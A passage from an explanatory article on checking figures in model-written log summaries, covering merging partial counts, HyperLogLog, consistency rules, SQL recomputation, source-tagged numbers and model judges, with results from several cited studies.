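A tool can handle ambiguity before or after it runs a query. *TraceSQL* (2026) estimates whether a query answers its question, and one of its checks is whether the database's documentation explains its time zones well enough. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses a prompt to get one query from a model for each reasonable interpretation, and the prompt lists unclear time conventions as one reason there may be several. For 3 March, this could produce all three counts, and the tool could ask the user which one they meant.

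The simplest solution is to put the definition in the summary. "Three runs started on 3 March (UTC)" can be read only one way, and it is five words longer than "three runs". Xie and colleagues' tool also prints its query, which helps engineers who know LogQL but doesn't help most owners of fitness trackers.

### Merging partial summaries

Whether a tool can merge summaries of separate pieces of a log, as the Volvo tool does, depends on the figure. Here is the example log in two halves:

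| Figure | Rows 1–3 | Rows 4–6 | Whole log | How to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3 | 3 | 6 | Add |
| Summed duration (minutes) | 36.5 | 95 | 131.5 | Add |
| Longest run (minutes) | 25 | 45 | 45 | Take the larger |
| Median duration (minutes) | 10 | 30 | 22.5 | Impossible from these two figures |
| Dates with a start | 2 | 2 | 3 | Impossible from these two figures |

The first half has starts on 2 and 3 March and the second on 3 and 4 March. Adding the two counts gives 4, because 3 March counts twice, and taking the larger gives 2. No cleverer rule would help. If the runs in the second half had started on 5 and 6 March, both partial summaries would still report two dates, but the whole log would have four. A model that sees only "2" and "2" can at best guess. In general, for two sets of dates *A* and *B*,

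$$|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B|$$

and the partial counts leave out the last term, the number of dates that both halves share. The same problem affects counts of users, machines or error types, which are common in log summaries.

When a log is split in two, the busy times of the parts add up to the correct total only if no run in one part overlaps a run in the other. The halves in the table have no such overlap, so their busy times of 31.5 and 85 minutes add up to the correct 116.5. Splitting the log between runs 5 and 6 would give 96.5 and 30 minutes, or 126.5 in total, because the ten minutes when those runs overlap would be counted twice.

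Working in pieces does not always cause errors. Belcak and colleagues found that strong models lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks when they regularly condensed their earlier work to keep the context short. For a log, accuracy depends on whether the condensed notes keep enough information. A model can get the correct count of 3 from notes that list the dates, but not from notes that give only the number of dates.

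Lists of dates are short, but a list of every user in a large log may be long. In their experiments, Song, Yin and colleagues got their estimates from HyperLogLog, an older method that avoids storing the list. It uses each user's ID to compute a number and a position in a row of small counters, then stores the number at that position if it is larger than the one already there. A user who appears again produces the same position and number, so the counters don't change. To merge the counters from two pieces of data, a program keeps the larger number at each position. The researchers split data into as many as 256 pieces and always got the same estimate as from a single pass.

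The estimate has a typical relative error of about

$$\frac{1.04}{\sqrt{m}}$$

for *m* counters, or 2.3% for the 2,048 they used. With 1,000 distinct users, that is an error of about 23. Such an estimate is enough to decide whether more than 100 users were affected when the true number is far from 100, but a summary should introduce it with "about". If the reader needs the exact number and the log is already in a database, an ordinary query over the whole table will count the distinct users without any merging by the model.

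## Tests of checking a finished summary against the log

A model can misreport a figure even when a database computed it, and many products let the model write freely. The other main remedy is to check the summary after the model has written it. A program can test whether the figures in the summary are consistent with each other, or recompute each figure from the log. A second model can instead compare the summary with the log and mark the errors.

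### Consistency rules

A consistency rule compares the figures in a summary with each other and doesn't need the log. Parts must add up to their total, no single run can last longer than the time span, and the longest run can't be shorter than the average one. The number of runs times their average duration must equal their total duration, apart from rounding.

In the wrong summary of the example log, the server ran 8 jobs in a week, five succeeded and two failed, and the longest took 45 seconds. A program that adds 5 and 2 finds that the total doesn't match 8. But if a model then changed the counts to "five succeeded and three failed", the summary would pass this check. The 45 seconds would also pass a check that no job lasted longer than the week.

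The rules work better when a summary contains more figures. Suppose this one also gave the correct average duration, 21.9 minutes, and the correct summed duration, 131.5 minutes. The invented count would then fail:

$$8 \times 21.9 = 175.2 \ne 131.5$$

The correct count gives 131.4, and the small difference comes from rounding the average. Rounding matters more in longer logs. With 1,000 runs, an average rounded to a tenth of a minute leaves a margin of 50 minutes, enough to hide two missing runs of average length.

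*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) tests such rules on tables from simulated cancer trials. The program recalculates percentages, checks that averages lie between the minimum and the maximum, and compares counts across related tables. The test used ten sets of tables, each in a clean version and a version with 15 planted errors. When the tables used the row labels the program was written for, it found every error and raised no false alarms.

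Lu and colleagues then reworded the labels, and the program found only 53% of the errors, or 59% when it also accepted labels with similar spelling. When GPT-5.2 matched the new labels to the expected ones and code still did the arithmetic, the program found 99%. Seven biostatisticians, who each spent between 15 minutes and an hour on one set, found 47%, and about half of what they flagged was not a planted error. Lu and colleagues planted only errors of the kinds their rules cover, so the 99% does not measure how well the program finds other kinds. Summaries of logs also have the rewording problem, because they may refer to the same rows as "jobs" in one sentence and "runs" in the next.

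### Searching for the number

A simple way to check a text against its source data is to search the data for each number in the text. The research system in *Nomad* (2026) searches the sources cited near a number, then all the other sources cited in the report. The system in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) compares each figure in a results table with a list of measured values and blanks out any figure not within 1% of a measured value.

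This kind of check can catch an invented number, but not a true number attached to the wrong quantity. "The server was busy for 39 hours" passes, because 39 hours is the time span of the example log. The whole wrong summary could also pass if the program ignores units and labels. It would find 5 and 2 as run numbers, 8 in the start times of two runs that began just after 08:00, and 45 as the length in minutes of the longest run.

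The longer the list of true values, the more likely a wrong number is to match one by chance. If the list has 100 values between 1 and 1,000, each about 7% larger than the one before, a check that accepts anything within 1% of a listed value will accept nearly 30% of the range (on a logarithmic scale).

In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested how often a search finds the right source for a value. They searched basketball reports for values from the game data and linked each match to a field containing that value. The links were correct 35% of the time in reports by GPT-3.5 and 46% in reports by GPT-4. Several players in a game may well have the same number of rebounds, so finding the number does not establish which player it belongs to.

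### Recomputation

Recomputation avoids this problem by calculating what each number is supposed to measure. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018) describes the basic procedure, in which a program translates a claim into an SQL query, runs it, and compares the result with the figure in the text. The table shows this procedure applied to the repaired summary, which reports three failed runs, and to the claim about 39 hours.

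| Claim | What the query computes | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The server ran 8 jobs" | Number of rows | 6 | Wrong |
| "Five succeeded" | Rows with status "ok" | 3 | Wrong |
| "Three failed" | Rows with status "failed" | 3 | Correct |
| "The longest took 45 seconds" | Longest duration in seconds | 2,700 | Wrong |
| "The server was busy for 39 hours" | Busy time in hours | 1.94 | Wrong |
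| "Over the past week" | Time span in hours | 39 | Unsupported |

The comparison needs a tolerance, because summaries round their figures. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, lets data providers or developers choose between an exact match, a rounded match and an approximate match. For an approximate match, the text must contain a word such as "about", and the stated figure *x* must be close enough to the true value *v*:

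$$|x - v| \le \max(\delta,\ \rho\,|v|)$$

Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a relative one. If ρ is 5% and there is no fixed margin, "busy for about 120 minutes" passes, because the busy time is 116.5 minutes and the margin is 5.8 minutes. The same figure fails as a summed duration, because the true sum is 131.5 minutes, which is 11.5 minutes higher. A relative margin is less suitable for counts, since 5% would allow any number from 950 to 1,050 if 1,000 jobs failed.

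Whether a figure passes the check can depend on how the check handles rounding. In Solatorio's demonstration, a model gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69%, and the exact-match setting flagged it because the database had 5.69201612823412. The rounded match can be too lenient because it rounds both figures before comparing them. With rounding to whole numbers, it would accept 6.4% for a true value of 5.7%, because both round to 6. It would be safer to round only the true value and require the text to match it.

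#### Translating claims into queries

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* calls translation into SQL the most challenging step, but current models seem to do it well in favourable set-ups. In *Evergreen*, Lee, Yeom and colleagues (2026) checked 32 claims, half of them unsupported, from or based on summaries of restaurant reviews and customer-support conversations. A model translated each claim into a query, and the researchers found that every query was equivalent to one they had written themselves.

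Lee and colleagues' system reached an F1 score of 0.94 out of 1. F1 combines the share of unsupported claims that a system flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The best competing method, in which a model wrote and ran Python code, scored 0.83. However, Lee and colleagues told the models what vague words meant, for example, that "common" meant at least 10%. They also took their reference answers from a version of the same system with hand-written queries.

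Checking each claim cost $5.05 with a strong model and $0.18 with a much weaker one, which had an F1 score of 0.87. The Python method cost $1.29. Most of the money went on having models read reviews and conversations. Writing the query took ten seconds and cost only about $0.05. A log with a status column doesn't need that reading, so checking a summary with 20 figures might cost about a dollar.

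Models did worse on larger databases without these aids. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims, using databases with an average of 4.6 million records in 11 tables. The models could run SQL queries and had to label each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to decide. Seventeen models scored below 55%, compared with 33% for guessing, and the best, GPT-5 mini, scored 83%. Its queries ran successfully 93% of the time, so most of its mistakes were not syntax errors.

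GPT-5 mini recognised 95% of the contradicted claims, but it also called more than a fifth of the supported ones contradicted. In a mostly accurate summary with 5 wrong figures out of 100, a checker with these rates would find nearly all 5 but also flag about 20 correct ones, so about four out of five flags would be mistaken. The rate of false alarms should be lower for a single log, because it is simpler than 11 linked tables.

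Models also had trouble with unsupported figures. GPT-5 mini identified 78% of the claims that the database could not settle, and Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 68%. If a summary of the example log mentions processor load, a checker that treats every claim as checkable may query the wrong column. Some smaller open models instead often declined to judge claims they could have checked.

### Automatic checkers in 2021

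Checkers from before the current generation of models were much less reliable. In the 2021 competition, Thomson and Reiter tested them on 30 basketball reports with 622 known mistakes. The table gives the results for the four automatic checkers and for one that a human annotator used as an aid.

| Checker | Mistakes found | Flags that were right | Wrong numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra | 69% | 76% | 78% |
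| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% | 70% |
| Laval University | 50% | 33% | 44% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% | 21% |
| Laval University with one annotator | 84% | 88% | 86% |

The best automatic checker used fixed rules to generate true sentences from the game data, picked those most similar to the sentence being checked, and used a language model to look for differences. Eurecom's checker came closest to recomputation. It extracted claims, identified the player and statistic in each, and queried the data. It looked mainly for wrong numbers but still missed about four fifths of them. An exact query helps little if the program misses the claim or misidentifies the player.

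Every automatic checker missed the same 84 mistakes. Only 8% of these were in plain numbers, compared with 33% of all mistakes. Many involved a comparison, such as a report that one team was "out-scoring" another 28–28. Another 14 were in phrases such as "the only other" player to reach ten points. A program can check such a phrase only by looking at every player on the team and at what the report has already mentioned. In a log summary, checking "Run 3 was the only other failure" would likewise require looking at every run and at what the summary has already mentioned.

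### References that software replaces with values

A checker doesn't have to guess what a number refers to if the model states it. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had models write the name of a data field in place of its value, and a program then inserted the value. For the example log, a model might write:

```
The longest run took {{longest_run_minutes}} minutes.
```

The model writes a reference to a field in the data, and a program replaces it with the number in that field. The model therefore can't miscopy the number, but it can choose the wrong field. This was rare in a test on 20 basketball games, where people judged 99.8% of GPT-3.5's references and 99.5% of GPT-4's correct. The references also reduced the average time people took to check the text by 20%. However, in the tests with data about games and fictional people, up to 4% of texts contained at least one reference that the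 program could not replace.

Solatorio's Proof-Carrying Numbers lets the model write the number but requires a tag that identifies its source. A program compares the number with the source value and marks it as verified if they match. Untagged or mismatched numbers stay unmarked, so a number is not falsely verified when the model omits its tag. Solatorio proves that every marked number matches a stored value under the chosen tolerance, and argues that the comparison takes negligible time compared with generating the text. He does not measure how much the method reduces errors, and he leaves totals and ratios for later work. The method covers only stored values, so software would have to compute any totals first.

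Both methods leave the surrounding words to the model. It could write "the server was busy for" and then insert a valid reference to the time span. The summary would then present the 39-hour time span as busy time, with a mark if the system uses one.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, settle each claim before the model writes anything. Software chooses which findings to report and inserts the numbers and the direction of each effect, and the model adds only linking text. They tested this on results from medical trials, with 120 reports per method, and counted reports that reversed an effect, such as calling a decrease an increase. Among reports with a clear direction, 12.0% of those written freely reversed an effect, compared with 14.3% when the model chose the values for a template and none when software settled the claims. The last result is expected, because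 the software copies the direction from the data, but the 14.3% shows that templates don't prevent wrong statements if a model fills them in.

The method was also faster. For reports on brain scans, a DeepSeek model took 77 seconds with fixed claims and 112 seconds with free writing, because fixed claims gave it less to read and write. However, someone has to define the possible claims for each kind of data, and the summaries would be less flexible.

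### Model judges

A model judge works without queries or tags and can assess words such as "steadily". In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared six model judges with human annotators on 1,200 short texts written from data, including weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Both groups marked each faulty passage and assigned it to one of six categories, such as contradictory or misleading. The researchers tested 230 crowdworkers to find careful annotators and accepted 50, of whom 45 took part.

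The first two columns of scores show how far each judge's marks overlapped with the annotators', where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Judge | Overlap, same category | Overlap, any category | Texts with no error marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.45 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.46 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 0.23 | 0.39 | 44% |
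| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.35 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 7% |

This agreement is only moderate, but people agreed with one another no better than the strongest judges agreed with them. The share of texts rated free of errors ranged from 5% to 44% depending on the judge, compared with 29% for the annotators.

To find out who was right, Kasner and colleagues examined 108 of the judges' marks on these texts and 108 of the annotators'. They considered 48% of the judges' marks and 45% of the annotators' fully correct, and 24% and 29%, respectively, completely wrong. Many of the rest identified a real problem but put it in the wrong category. The judges' sample included equal numbers from each category, so these percentages do not measure how often a typical mark is right. Some judges flagged harmless rounding, and some misread the data, for example by stating that a forecast had no wind-speed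 measurements when it did.

Language-model judges are far cheaper than human annotators. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $3.60 with o3-mini and $500 with crowdworkers. All six judges date from late 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may well be more accurate.

A judge that reads the log directly has the same difficulty with counting as the model that wrote the summary. In Lee and colleagues' test, the judges that read the data directly tended to label claims with exact quantities as unsupported, including a true claim that 776 customers had complained about drivers. They also missed evidence in data that didn't fit into their context.

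Matching numbers can also mislead judges. Fan and colleagues tested FActScore, which uses a model to check a text fact by fact. It gave a perfect score to a report that turned a decrease into an increase, because the report's numbers appeared in the source. A correct report of a rise from 2.77 to 5.76 scored zero because the source did not describe the increase in similar words.

In the same study, having a model check and rewrite its own draft lowered the rate of reversed effects only from 12.0% to 10.1%, a difference of about two reports that could easily be chance. For the brain-scan reports, the extra step more than doubled the number of tokens and raised the time from 112 to 295 seconds.

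### Errors that pass the checks

All these methods start from what the summary contains, so they can miss what it leaves out. Every figure in "Three runs succeeded, and the longest took 45 minutes" may be correct, but a reader would not learn that three other runs failed. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, look for omissions by also checking whether each fact in the data follows from the text. On restaurant descriptions, their method agreed with a hand-written script 93% of the time on whether a text had any error. Checking for every fact works when a text should mention them all, but a log summary has to leave out most rows. A developer could instead list the facts that every summary must include, such as the number of failures, and check only for those.

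Misleading emphasis is harder to catch with a rule. In one of Fan and colleagues' datasets, 10,041 connections in the brain differed between people with and without obesity, but only 8 did once the analysis adjusted for body mass index. A report that gave only the larger number would pass a check that recomputes its numbers but still suggest the wrong conclusion. Their software prevents this by linking the two numbers, but only because someone anticipated the problem.

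If a log is wrong, checking a summary against it confirms the mistake, as with the messages wrongly marked "fatal" at Volvo. If the server had recorded run 5 twice, the summary and the query would both give seven runs, and only another record could show that there were six.

Finally, the checker can misread a claim in the same way as the writer. If both take "busy" to mean the summed duration, the query confirms the wrong figure of 131.5 minutes. This is more likely when the same model writes both the summary and the query. A person could notice the mistake by reading the query. *Scrutinizer* (2020) is designed around experts who do such checks, and aims to reduce the time they spend on each claim. Lee and colleagues' system also cites the rows behind each verdict. Two rows can prove that at least two runs failed, but an exact count depends on every row, so a person can check it by eye for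 six runs but not for a million.
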